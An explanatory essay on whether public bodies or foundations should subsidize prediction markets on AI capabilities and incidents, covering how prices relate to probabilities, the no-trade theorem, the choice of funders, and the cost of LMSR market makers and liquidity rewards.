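# Should Public Bodies Subsidize Information Markets on AI Incidents and Capabilities?

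## What is a prediction market, and what would a public subsidy pay for?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Some economists prefer the name "information market" (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice*, 2006). The contracts are called event contracts, a term also used by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these exchanges.

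In 2007 the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making", as Asterisk (2026) recounts. Exchanges now offer contracts on elections, interest rates, the weather and, most of all, sport. Contracts on artificial intelligence also exist, on a small scale. A government or a foundation could pay for more and better contracts on AI capabilities (what systems can do) or AI incidents (events in which a system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted against its operators' intentions).

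### One contract, from listing to settlement

Take a contract on the statement "an AI model scores 80% on a named benchmark by 30 June", a benchmark being a standard set of test problems. Before anyone can trade it, somebody has to write its rules: which version of the benchmark, whether a developer's own announcement counts or only a score that the benchmark's organizers have posted, what happens if the organizers withdraw the test in May. The rules also name a settlement source, the publication or body whose word decides the outcome. A CFTC-registered exchange can then list the contract without the agency's prior approval, provided the exchange certifies that the contract complies with the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* explains. (The rules are moving: the CFTC approved a new one on some kinds of event contract on 4 December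 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).)

Trading opens in January. One trader thinks the chance is about 40% and offers 30 cents for "yes". Another thinks it is 20% and pays 70 cents for "no". The exchange holds their combined $1. In March a laboratory releases a model that scores 74%, people who follow the field start buying "yes", and its price climbs to 55 cents. The first trader can sell now for a profit of 25 cents, or wait. After 30 June the exchange settles the contract by checking the settlement source and paying $1 to whoever holds the winning side. The exchange earns its income from transaction fees. Unlike a bookmaker, it does not bet against its customers (*What's a Safe Bet on the Prediction Market?*, 2026).

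### When 30 cents means 30%

A contract that pays $1 with probability 40% is worth 40 cents on average. If it sells for 30 cents, a trader who thinks the probability is 40% has reason to keep buying as the price rises toward 40 cents. Traders whose estimates are below the price have reason to sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out where that is. Suppose traders are cautious in one standard way, which economists call log utility: an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. A trader with wealth *y* who puts the probability at *q* will then want to hold, at price *π*,

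*x* = *y* (*q* − *π*) / (*π* (1 − *π*))

contracts, a negative number meaning a sale. Purchases must equal sales, so these holdings have to add up to zero across all traders. If wealth has no connection with opinion, that happens only when *π* equals the average of the *q*'s. Three equally rich traders with estimates of 10%, 30% and 50% produce a price of 30 cents. Double the wealth of the most optimistic one and the price goes to 35 cents, because richer traders count for more. That may even help, if people grow rich in these markets by being right. But the price is an average of opinions, and it will be close to the truth only if the people holding them know something.

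The economist Charles Manski objected, in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, that a price can reveal much less than this. He assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, so they stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their own estimate. When "yes" trades at 30 cents, a dollar buys 3.3 contracts on "yes" but only 1.4 on "no". If traders are equally rich, 70% of them must buy "no" for the two sides to match, so the price shows only that 70% put the chance below 30%. If the "no" buyers think the event nearly impossible and the "yes" buyers put it barely above 30%, the average estimate is about 9%. If the "no" buyers put it just under 30% and the "yes" buyers are certain it will happen, the average is about 51%.

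Few people bet their whole wealth on a small disagreement, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the problem mostly shrinks once traders have an ordinary dislike of risk. When traders' estimates were spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of their average. The gap was very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents and largest near zero and $1. It also grew as opinions spread further apart, which matters for AI because informed people disagree a great deal about it.

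Trading fees and delayed payouts also distort prices. If a trade costs 2 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 31% has no reason to correct a price of 30 cents. The delay matters more because it ties up traders' money. Suppose a contract on an AI catastrophe within the year trades at 3 cents, and a well-informed trader thinks the true chance is close to zero. To profit, the trader must buy "no" at 97 cents and wait a year to collect $1, a return of about 3%. If a government bond pays 4%, the trader will buy the bond instead of correcting the price.

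Studies of betting have long found that people overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favorite–longshot bias. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests for it in 588 million trades on Polymarket, one of the two leading exchanges. Purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents for every dollar spent, although the margin of error includes zero. With every contract given equal weight, the loss was about 6 cents. With related contracts grouped together (all the candidates in one election, say) and each group given equal weight, there was a gain of 4 cents. Because the result depends on the weighting, it doesn't support applying a standard correction to cheap contracts. This makes prices for rare AI disasters hard to interpret. A 3% risk is three times a 1% risk, but fees, the wait for a payout and a taste for longshots could easily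 produce the difference in price.

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that the price of a sports contract behaves like a probability in the middle of the contract's life but not in the final minutes.

### Finding someone to trade with

Polymarket and Kalshi, the other leading exchange, both use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A new trader can accept an offer or post one and wait. This works well when many people want to trade. When few do, the best offer to buy the benchmark contract might be 20 cents and the best offer to sell 45 cents, and the midpoint of 32.5 cents is hardly a forecast. Such a market lacks liquidity, meaning that nobody can trade much without moving the price far. An expert who knows the answer could earn only a few dollars there, and so will probably not trade.

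A market maker is a person or program that always offers both to buy and to sell. Trading firms do this for profit in markets with many traders. In markets with few, a sponsor can set up an automated market maker, which uses a formula to raise the price as people buy and lower it as they sell. The best-known formula is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which caps the sponsor's loss at an amount known in advance.

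Some prediction markets use play money. On Manifold, users trade in a currency they cannot spend, and they can write their own questions, which the big real-money exchanges do not allow. Play money prevents gambling losses, but it also removes some of the incentive to trade on valuable knowledge, because the reward is reputation or a prize offered by a sponsor.

### Tournaments, polls and insurance

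In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities and the organizers score them for accuracy. The forecasting site Metaculus works this way. Forecasters there don't trade, so they need no capital or trading partner, and a question with thirty participants can still yield a usable number. The organizers can also choose how to combine the forecasts, for instance by giving more weight to people with good records, whereas a market gives more weight to people who bet more money.

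In a poll of experts, which is simpler still, someone asks specialists for their estimates. The poll doesn't reward accuracy unless the organizer adds a reward, and its results go out of date unless someone repeats it. But a specialist with good data can do well without a market. In mid-2026, Polymarket traders gave a 34% chance that the year would be the hottest on record, and Kalshi traders gave 32%. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather projected 28%, within a few points of both exchanges.

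Like insurance, an event contract can offset a loss. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, describes an environmental hedge fund that used a Kalshi contract tied to California's auction of carbon allowances. Unlike insurance, though, an event contract pays its holder whether or not they suffered the loss. A subsidized market on AI incidents would therefore be a way to forecast harm, not a compensation fund.

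### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better. Here are three invented forecasts.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the benchmark score | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| A new model tops a leaderboard | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
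| A regulator confirms an incident | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

The average is 0.49 divided by 3, or about 0.16. Somebody who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Most of the forecaster's penalty comes from the third line, because squaring makes a large miss count much more than several small ones.

Calibration is a different property. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts at each probability, so three are not enough. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts may not be useful. Suppose some kind of AI incident happens in 5% of months. A forecaster who says "5%" every month is perfectly calibrated and will average a Brier score just under 0.05, far better than the one in the table, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell which months are riskier.

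Scores on different questions are therefore a poor guide to who forecasts better. The Asterisk article, whose writer runs a company that provides AI forecasters, could not compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus because they had too few questions in common.

### What a sponsor could pay for

A sponsor would need to provide different things for capability contracts and incident contracts. The benchmark contract is a capability contract, as would be one that paid if a model with freely downloadable weights led a named ranking on 31 December. Kalshi already runs weekly contracts on the best AI model and settles them using Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The Asterisk article argues that these contracts are useless for decisions because a week is too short and votes are a weak measure of ability.

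An incident contract might pay out if a national cybersecurity agency attributes a hospital shutdown to an AI agent by the end of the year, or if a named public register records more than 100 injuries involving AI systems in 2027. Incident contracts are much harder to settle than capability contracts because developers usually want to publicize high scores but may prefer to keep accidents quiet.

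A subsidy, in either case, is money that the sponsor expects to lose in order to draw informed traders. It could go to:

- The losses of a market maker. Suppose the sponsor's program starts at 30 cents and well-informed traders know that the chance is 50%. They buy 1,000 contracts at an average of 40 cents, pushing the price up to 50. The sponsor has taken in $400 and owes $500 on average, so it has paid about $100 to correct the price by 20 cents.
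- Liquidity rewards, which are payments to traders who leave offers standing in an order book. Polymarket pays such rewards, and Kalshi's liquidity incentive and market maker programs appear among the references of *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026).
- Prizes for the most accurate participants, which suit play-money markets and tournaments as well.
- Question writing, including the time of specialists who can spot an ambiguous rule before traders do.
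- Settlement: running the benchmark independently, investigating a reported accident, or maintaining the register that a contract relies on.

Unlike the other spending, spending on settlement produces something useful even if nobody trades. For example, a public register of AI accidents would be useful to regulators without a market. Covering a market maker's losses pays only for trading and the resulting forecast.

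The sponsor might be a science or technology ministry, a research agency, an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models) or a charitable foundation. A safety institute could supply test results to settle the markets, though its staff would then know some answers before the traders did. A foundation could start small without asking a legislature for money.

Any of them would be entering a fast-growing industry. Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Radde found in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) that the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket worldwide then rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sport. These monthly totals overstate the cash involved because they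 count each contract at its $1 face value, even if it sold for 10 cents, as Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains. Chernikova reports that sports contracts and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. The Asterisk writer found about $25 million of trading on the two exchanges, from the start of 2024 to March 2026, on which laboratory would have the best AI model.

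## Why would public or charitable money be needed?

Nobody had to subsidize the contracts on which laboratory has the best AI model. Bettors wanted them, and the exchanges collected the fees. Anyone who asks a ministry or a foundation to pay for other AI contracts has to explain why the exchanges won't supply those as well. The usual explanation combines four claims:

1. Forecasts of AI capabilities and incidents would help people make better decisions.
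2. People who know something will not trade on it in an unsubsidized market, because there they can win only what somebody else loses.
3. Few people would knowingly lose money in these markets, either to protect themselves against a risk or for fun.
4. Anyone can read the price for free, so each person who would use it waits for another to pay.

A contract has to meet all four conditions to justify a subsidy. A sponsor's money is wasted if, for example, gamblers already trade heavily in the market or one firm wants the forecast enough to pay for it.

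### What the forecasts would be for

The most direct recent appeal for money is *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, published in May 2026 in Justified Posteriors, the newsletter of economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell. It asks AI laboratories, large technology firms and philanthropic donors to fund markets on AI's economic effects. It starts from the fact that experts disagree enormously about those effects, and almost none of them has a financial reason to work out which occupations will shrink, and when.

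Meanwhile, workers and governments have to make decisions. A displaced bookkeeper may need years to retrain, and the training is worth little if the new occupation disappears too. A government considering extending unemployment benefits in one industry needs to know whether the workers are between jobs or their jobs are gone for good.

A short online post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, gives a reason closer to AI safety. Markets could keep the public and policymakers informed about what happens inside AI labs, partly by getting insiders to leak what they know. The post acknowledges that some of these leaks would be dangerous.

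These are good reasons to want forecasts, but they don't justify paying any price for precision. A forecast is worth buying when it could change what somebody does. Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish point out in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) that most people would do the same thing whether a forecast was 60% or 63%, and often even if it was 75%.

### Why informed people may refuse to trade

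People who buy shares can expect to gain over the years even if they know no more than anyone else, because companies produce wealth and pass some of it on. Event contracts produce no wealth, so one trader's gain is another's loss, and the exchange's fees reduce the total. To profit, an informed trader therefore needs people who know less and are willing to trade anyway.

Willing traders may be hard to find. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, the economists Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the no-trade theorem. It applies to traders who are rational and all know this about one another, dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already bought whatever insurance they want. Private information alone will never get such people to trade, because an offer to trade is itself evidence of what the other side knows.

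The following version of their example shows how this works, using an event contract priced at 50 cents instead of an abstract bet. There are five possible situations, only one of which is real.

| Situation | Probability | Chance that "yes" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Ann cannot tell situation 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Bob cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The real situation is 3, so Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4. She gives "yes" a two-thirds chance and wants to buy. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, gives "yes" a one-third chance, and wants to sell. Each expects to make about 17 cents on the contract.

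Now suppose Ann and Bob each consider why the other is willing to trade. In situation 5, Ann would know that "yes" was a bad bet and would not buy. So if Bob knew only that the situation was 4 or 5, and Ann offered to buy, he could infer that it was 4, where "yes" is a strong favorite, and he would refuse to sell. Ann knows that the situation is 3 or 4 and can work out that Bob would refuse in 4. If he accepts, it must be 3, and she is paying 50 cents for something worth exactly 50 cents. Bob reaches the same conclusion from his side. If they dislike risk even slightly, neither will trade.

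Milgrom and Stokey's more important conclusion for a sponsor is that people have no reason to spend money finding private information if they cannot profit from it.

People do trade in enormous volumes, and Milgrom himself was among the 22 economists who called on governments in 2008 to lift unnecessary restrictions on prediction markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026). The no-trade theorem's assumptions are extreme. In the model, prices come to reflect everybody's information without a single trade, whereas on a real exchange somebody has to post an offer. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the model leaves out how a price forms, because it assumes that every trader can calculate the right one.

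A weaker claim survives, which Whitaker and Mazlish illustrate with poker. A good player who finds only champions at the table will play less or leave. Similarly, experts who can trade only with other experts will trade little, and the gap between buying and selling prices will be wide. A subsidy changes this because the experts know that the sponsor's market maker is meant to lose money.

### Who else is willing to lose?

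Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and an investor in Polymarket, divides those who could take the losses in a prediction market into naive traders, hedgers and buyers of information, according to HODL FM's *Vitalik Buterin warns prediction markets risk*. A sponsor is a buyer of information and is needed only where there are too few naive traders and hedgers.

Naive traders mostly want a quick result. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 staked on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match then in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. A five-year contract on the number of paralegals will not attract more money than the Wimbledon market did. Science and technology made up only about 1.2% of a year's trading volume on Polymarket and Kalshi, according to the essay *How AI will save prediction markets*.

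Dramatic stories are an exception because they attract bettors. When laboratories raced in 2023 to reproduce a supposed room-temperature superconductor, a Kalshi contract on it drew hundreds of thousands of dollars. Contracts on the timing of strikes on Iran drew about $529 million in early 2026. An AI disaster would presumably attract bettors too, but mostly after it had reached the news, when a warning is much less useful.

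Whitaker and Mazlish did not expect prediction markets to expand dramatically even if every legal obstacle fell. They were wrong about that, since volume has multiplied since they wrote. But most of the growth has come from sport, as one would expect from their account of gamblers.

Some traders are hedgers, who trade to offset a risk they already carry, as the carbon fund did with a Kalshi contract. Whitaker and Mazlish think hedgers are rare because firms care about what an event does to prices, and banks already sell protection against price changes. Andy Hall of Stanford University is far more hopeful, but concedes in Free Systems' *Building the truth machine* that political markets have almost no hedgers today. His example of a potential hedger is a New York business owner who buys "yes" on a tax increase, so that the payout covers part of the new bill. One reader replied that such an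 owner would want a payment that grows with the tax, but an event contract pays the same $1 whether the loss is large or small.

A translation agency that bought contracts on a fall in translators' employment would face the same difficulty. Buterin adds that most prediction markets pay no interest on the money they hold, which makes them "very unappealing for hedging" (The Block, *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to*, 2026). Insurers may be the most likely to hedge against AI incidents, since a company that covered many hospitals against software failures would lose on all of them at once. But an insurer could not hedge much in an empty market, so somebody would still have to pay to get trading started.

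### Why each user waits for another to pay

A price on a public exchange is what economists call a public good. One person can read it without leaving less for anyone else, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Hall's argument for subsidies centers on this problem, holding that a good market on AI safety legislation could have enormous social value that no trader collects.

Suppose a market on AI failures in hospitals needs a $200,000 subsidy, and ten hospital groups would each gain $50,000 from the forecast. Together they would gain $500,000, but no group will pay $200,000 for a $50,000 benefit. If they try to pool voluntary contributions, each group does best by contributing nothing and using the forecast the others paid for. Charging for access doesn't solve the problem, because the forecast is a single number that a subscriber can easily share.

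The argument for public or charitable money is weaker when one user has a large stake. An insurer that stood to gain $300,000 would probably pay the whole cost and let the hospitals see the price for free. Industries also sometimes share costs through trade associations. A sponsor should check for such a buyer before concluding that only public money will work.

The waiting problem is a reason for somebody to fund public forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts should come from trading. Supporters of the argument tend to overlook this. If a free forecast is a public good, so is a free report by a team of specialists or the published result of a forecasting tournament. The case for funding a market depends on whether it yields more information for the same money.

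### What the 2026 essay would buy

The essay in Justified Posteriors argues that informed people stay away from markets that lack liquidity, but that a market cannot gain liquidity without them. Early funding could solve this problem. The essay proposes that sponsors pay for liquidity rewards, which Polymarket already allows outsiders to fund, instead of taking on the risk of a market maker. Once enough people trade, the market may be able to continue without this funding.

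Most of the proposed contracts concern work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly figures on employment and wages in about 830 occupations, and a contract could pay out if the number of people in one of them fell below a stated level in one, two or five years. Such a contract would not isolate AI's share of the change, and the essay argues firmly against trying to, because nobody can observe what "caused" a fall. The essay also proposes contracts on capabilities, including scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and the "coffee test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house. If traders expected rapid progress on capabilities and little change in employment, the difference would be a forecast of how slowly firms will adopt AI.

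The list does not include accidents. The essay's argument is harder to extend to AI incidents because it relies on large official statistics that no single trader could distort, and no comparable statistics exist for AI incidents.

The essay acknowledges uncertainty about the cost: "We don't have a good sense of how much sponsorship volume is necessary". To help find out, Fradkin and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, later asked donors for $250,000 in *Well-capitalized prediction markets for measuring AI's economic impacts*, a proposal on Manifund, a site where people fund charitable projects. The money would pay for four months of work on contracts, legal questions and the size of the subsidy, but none of it would subsidize trading. The two economists guess that the full program would cost on the order of $10 million.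 They had raised nothing when they posted the request. They say one way the project could fail is that traders, even with good incentives, may be unable to forecast the economy much better than other methods do.

Cheaper alternatives already exist. The essay dismissed Metaculus contests as having few participants and small rewards, but a Metaculus employee replied in the comments that its tournament on AI and jobs had a $35,000 prize pool and a team of paid forecasters. The full program would cost more than 280 times as much as that prize pool.

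### Comparing the funders

A government is the most suitable funder for something that everybody can use. Even Whitaker and Mazlish allow that a government might sensibly subsidize some markets, since it doesn't need to charge the users. But governments are slow, because an agency normally has to write a specification, invite bids and defend its choice. By then, the AI model in a market's question may be obsolete.

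The political obstacles are worse. Minnesota passed a law in 2026 that makes prediction markets a crime (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, 2026, *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting*). Semafor's *New VC fund to focus on prediction markets* reports that Arizona has filed 20 criminal charges against Kalshi and that a bill in the US Senate would outlaw sports betting on both big exchanges. A federal agency could end up paying for trades on an exchange that a state was prosecuting.

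The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) suggests that governments could avoid the expense. Its example is a market, in early 2020, on whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would conclude a year later that it should have endorsed masks. The CDC would sell a "yes" and a "no" contract together for $1 and pay $1 to the holder of the winning contract, at no net cost. But the CDC would be judging its own past advice with other people's money at stake. And if the market costs the sponsor nothing, traders can win only one another's money, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere.

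A foundation can act within weeks and drop a bad contract without a hearing. But many donors came to this subject because they think AI is very dangerous, and someone who funds a market to "wake up" the public hopes to see a particular price. Paying a market maker doesn't let them set that price, because anyone who thinks it too high can sell. However, they do choose the questions, and a list of only disasters gives a grim impression even if every price is accurate. A donor could reduce this problem by letting skeptics write half the list.

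The Justified Posteriors essay names AI laboratories and firms heavily exposed to AI as its first choice of sponsors, because they have the money and the most use for the answers. But a laboratory would be sponsoring bets on its own conduct, since it decides when to release a model, which scores to publish and how fully to describe an accident. Fradkin and Karger are considering a ban on trading by employees of the leading AI companies, which would help with part of this conflict but leave open who picks the questions. The conflict seems tolerable for contracts on national employment, since no laboratory controls the statistics. Contracts on incidents would require an independent body to take the laboratories' money and make every decision about how to spend it.

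Hall would look first to the exchanges for funding, since they could spend a little of their income from sport on political and policy contracts. They can afford to, as investors valued Kalshi at $11 billion and Polymarket at $9 billion early in 2026. But exchanges left to themselves list contracts that attract bettors, which by definition excludes those that need a subsidy. An exchange might be more willing to waive its fees on contracts that somebody else sponsors.

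### Gambling, popular contracts and private research

A sponsor that used Kalshi or Polymarket would be bringing customers to businesses that depend mainly on sports betting. Buterin, who has money in one of them, sees nothing wrong in principle with taking money from people with "dumb opinions" but finds something "cursed" about depending on it. Supporters of subsidies can answer that sponsored markets depend on it least, because the sponsor's losses replace the gamblers'. The sponsor could also use play money or a separate nonprofit exchange.

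That answer addresses the concern about money better than the concern about reputation. Hall argues that useful contracts would justify the exchanges' description of themselves as "truth machines" and set them apart from ordinary bookmakers. His critics fear that effect, and one commented under his essay that the phrase is a smokescreen for breaking state gambling laws. A public body that endorsed a few worthwhile AI contracts would make everything else on the site look more respectable, whichever market maker it used.

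Some AI contracts already trade briskly without help, as other critics point out, and sponsors should not subsidize those. But the popular ones are about which company will be ahead at the end of the month. Their success doesn't show that people would trade a contract on hospital accidents over three years.

The hardest objection to answer is that those who need forecasts can buy research. Companies hire consultants, and governments have intelligence agencies. Whitaker and Mazlish note that such teams give reasons and estimate the effects of different choices, while a market gives one number. A sponsored market also has to reward a whole crowd rather than a single research team. Graduates choosing a career cannot hire consultants, but a foundation could hire consultants and publish their report.

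*How AI will save prediction markets* reports that about 3% of accounts in Polymarket's records are skilled winners, and that they take more than 30% of the gains. Why not pay those people directly? A commenter on the essay replied that a market works like a public bounty because it can reach somebody the sponsor would never have thought to ask, such as an engineer who has just watched a safety test fail. If the answer doesn't depend on such hidden information, the commenter could not see why paying ten experts would be worse.

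The essay expresses hope that AI programs will trade in markets too dull for people, which would make a subsidy go further. But their operators would still need to be paid. One reader's AI trader on Manifold uses about $10 of computing a week and wins play money that the reader values at about $10. A sponsor also may not need a market to use AI forecasters. Anyone can ask several models the same question and take the median answer, and by May 2026 AI models were already approaching the accuracy of the crowd on Metaculus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

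## What does a subsidy buy, and what does it cost?

A sponsor that still prefers a market to hired specialists has to decide how much money to lose and who should receive it. It can run an automated market maker and let informed traders win money from it, or pay other people to keep offers open on an exchange. If a contract runs for years, someone also has to pay interest on the money that traders leave in it.

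### How the LMSR sets a price

Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule grew out of a way to pay a single forecaster. The forecaster's reward depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, so an honest estimate earns the most on average. With several forecasters, the sponsor gets several numbers. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) has them take turns revising one shared forecast. Anyone can replace the current number if they agree to pay the reward owed to the person who set it. The sponsor therefore pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last.

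Traders don't need to know any of this, because a program can sell them ordinary event contracts at prices that have the same effect. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe how to do this with a cost function. Let *q*₁ be the number of "yes" contracts that traders hold and *q*₂ the number of "no" contracts. The program keeps track of

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*)),

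where ln is the natural logarithm, exp is its inverse, and *b* is a number the sponsor chooses. Anyone who buys contracts pays the amount by which *C* rises. The price of a very small purchase of "yes" is

*p* = exp(*q*₁/*b*) / (exp(*q*₁/*b*) + exp(*q*₂/*b*)).

Before the first trade both quantities are zero, so the price is 50 cents. Buying "yes" raises it and buying "no" lowers it. The larger *b* is, the more contracts traders have to buy to move the price. Moving it from 50 cents to 60 takes about 4,055 "yes" contracts when *b* is $10,000 and a tenth as many when *b* is $1,000.

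The limit on the sponsor's loss follows from the first formula. *C* starts at *b* ln 2. If the event becomes certain and traders buy "yes" until the price is almost $1, *C* rises to almost exactly *q*₁, so the traders have paid *q*₁ − *b* ln 2. The sponsor owes them *q*₁ and has lost *b* ln 2, which is $6,931 when *b* is $10,000. The number of trades doesn't change this limit. If a careless trader pushes the price the wrong way and another trader pushes it back, the second trader's profit comes from the first trader's loss.

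Chen and Pennock point out that the program can collect information from even one informed person, who would have nobody to trade with on an empty exchange.

### What a good forecast earns

A trader who moves the price from *p* to *p*′ gains *b* ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens. If it doesn't, the result is *b* ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)), which is a loss if the trader raised the price.

Suppose *b* is $10,000, "yes" is priced at 10 cents, and a trader has good reason to think the chance is 30%. Raising the price to 30 cents means buying 13,499 contracts for $2,513. If the event happens, they pay out $13,499, for a profit of $10,986. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $2,513. If the chance really is 30%, the trader gains about $1,537 on average, so nobody who expects to find an error of this size will do research that costs more than that.

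Smaller errors are worth much less. The table shows four corrections, all with *b* at $10,000.

| Price move | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Average gain if the new price is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | $10,986 | $2,513 | $1,537 |
| 50% to 60% | $1,823 | $2,231 | $201 |
| 30% to 33% | $953 | $438 | $21 |
| 0.5% to 1% | $6,931 | $50 | $19 |

Halving an error cuts the reward for correcting it by roughly three quarters. A sponsor can therefore get large errors corrected quite cheaply, but has to pay a great deal for precision.

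### Why rare disasters are so expensive

The last row covers the kind of estimate that people worried about AI want most. A government should know if the chance of a catastrophe this year is 1% rather than 0.5%, but the person who found this out would earn $19 on average.

To make the discovery worth $1,500, the sponsor would have to raise *b* to about $770,000. The maximum loss is *b* ln(1/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the opening price of the outcome that occurs. It would be a larger multiple of *b* than before because the catastrophe contract opens at only half a cent. If the catastrophe happened, the sponsor could lose about $4.1 million.

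The expected loss is far smaller, because the catastrophe probably won't happen. Hanson showed that if the opening price is right, the sponsor's expected loss is at most *b* times the entropy of that price, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. Here that comes to about $24,000. If the true chance is instead 1%, the limit is about $45,000. A large foundation might accept that, but it would have to keep $4.1 million available for as long as the market ran. A public agency would also be paying millions to successful bettors in the week of a disaster, which few ministers would want to explain.

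Most of the money would not reward foresight either. The trader who had raised the price from 0.5 cents to 1 cent would collect about $535,000. The other $3.6 million or so would go to those who then raised it from 1 cent toward $1, some of whom might only have read the news quickly. The sponsor could reduce this waste by suspending trading as soon as a credible report appeared.

*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) presents a more systematic approach, in which the sponsor adds or removes liquidity over a contract's life so that expected losses follow a chosen schedule. Earlier work limited the sponsor's total loss but largely left open when the loss would occur and at what prices. The approach is more useful for a contract on a benchmark result due on a known date than for one on an accident, whose date can't be known in advance.

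Traders who think a low price is still too high have little reason to correct it. Suppose the price is 1 cent and a trader believes the chance is only 0.5%. With *b* at $770,000, bringing the price down to half a cent costs about $535,000 in "no" contracts, which earn about $3,900, or 0.7%, if the event doesn't happen. Almost nobody would tie up that much money for so little. A trader who thinks the price is too low needs less cash but must be willing to lose it 99 times in 100.

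A different formula would not remove the difficulty. Chen and Pennock proved that, for a given worst-case loss, no market maker can offer more liquidity than another at every price. The sponsor can choose one that offers more liquidity at extreme prices, but it will offer less at prices in the middle.

Better questions would help more. A sponsor interested in catastrophes could fund markets on lesser failures with probabilities between perhaps 10% and 90%, where a useful correction costs thousands of dollars rather than millions. It could then link the questions, so that traders could forecast the chance of a hospital shutdown *if* a model with a certain hacking ability becomes freely available. Hanson (2007) showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a single LMSR market on every combination of several events has no higher maximum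 expected loss than separate LMSR markets on each event. Computing power limits how many events can be linked, since thirty yes/no events have more than a billion combinations.

### Paying other people to make offers

Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes the move to the arrival of enough traders to do without the automated market maker. On an order book, a sponsor who wants more liquidity usually pays for it through rewards.

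Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes a daily pool of money for each rewarded market, which traders share according to the scores of their offers. About once a minute, at a random moment, the exchange scores each standing offer as its size multiplied by ((*v* − *s*)/*v*)², where *s* is the offer's distance from the middle of the market and *v* is the greatest distance that counts. If *v* is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent from the middle scores four times as much as an equally large offer 2 cents away. When the price is below 10 cents or above 90, traders earn nothing unless they offer both to buy and to sell.

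Anyone can now add to a reward pool. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* gives the example of a sponsor who deposits $1,000 with a limit of $100 a day, which pays for ten days of rewards. The sponsor gets no share of anyone's profits, and van Haaster notes in *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* that it can't take the money back if the market turns out badly.

In 2025, before Polymarket had a formal process for sponsoring markets, one of its active traders asked donors for $55,000 to improve its AI markets by funding rewards of $30 a day in each of ten markets for six months. Polymarket was then spending about $17,000 a day on rewards across the whole site, but only $5 a day on the question of whether an AI would win a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The trader guessed that $30 a day would significantly increase liquidity and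 that larger sums would bring diminishing returns. Because reward money benefits people who trade on the site, the trader declared an interest and offered to stay out of the sponsored markets.

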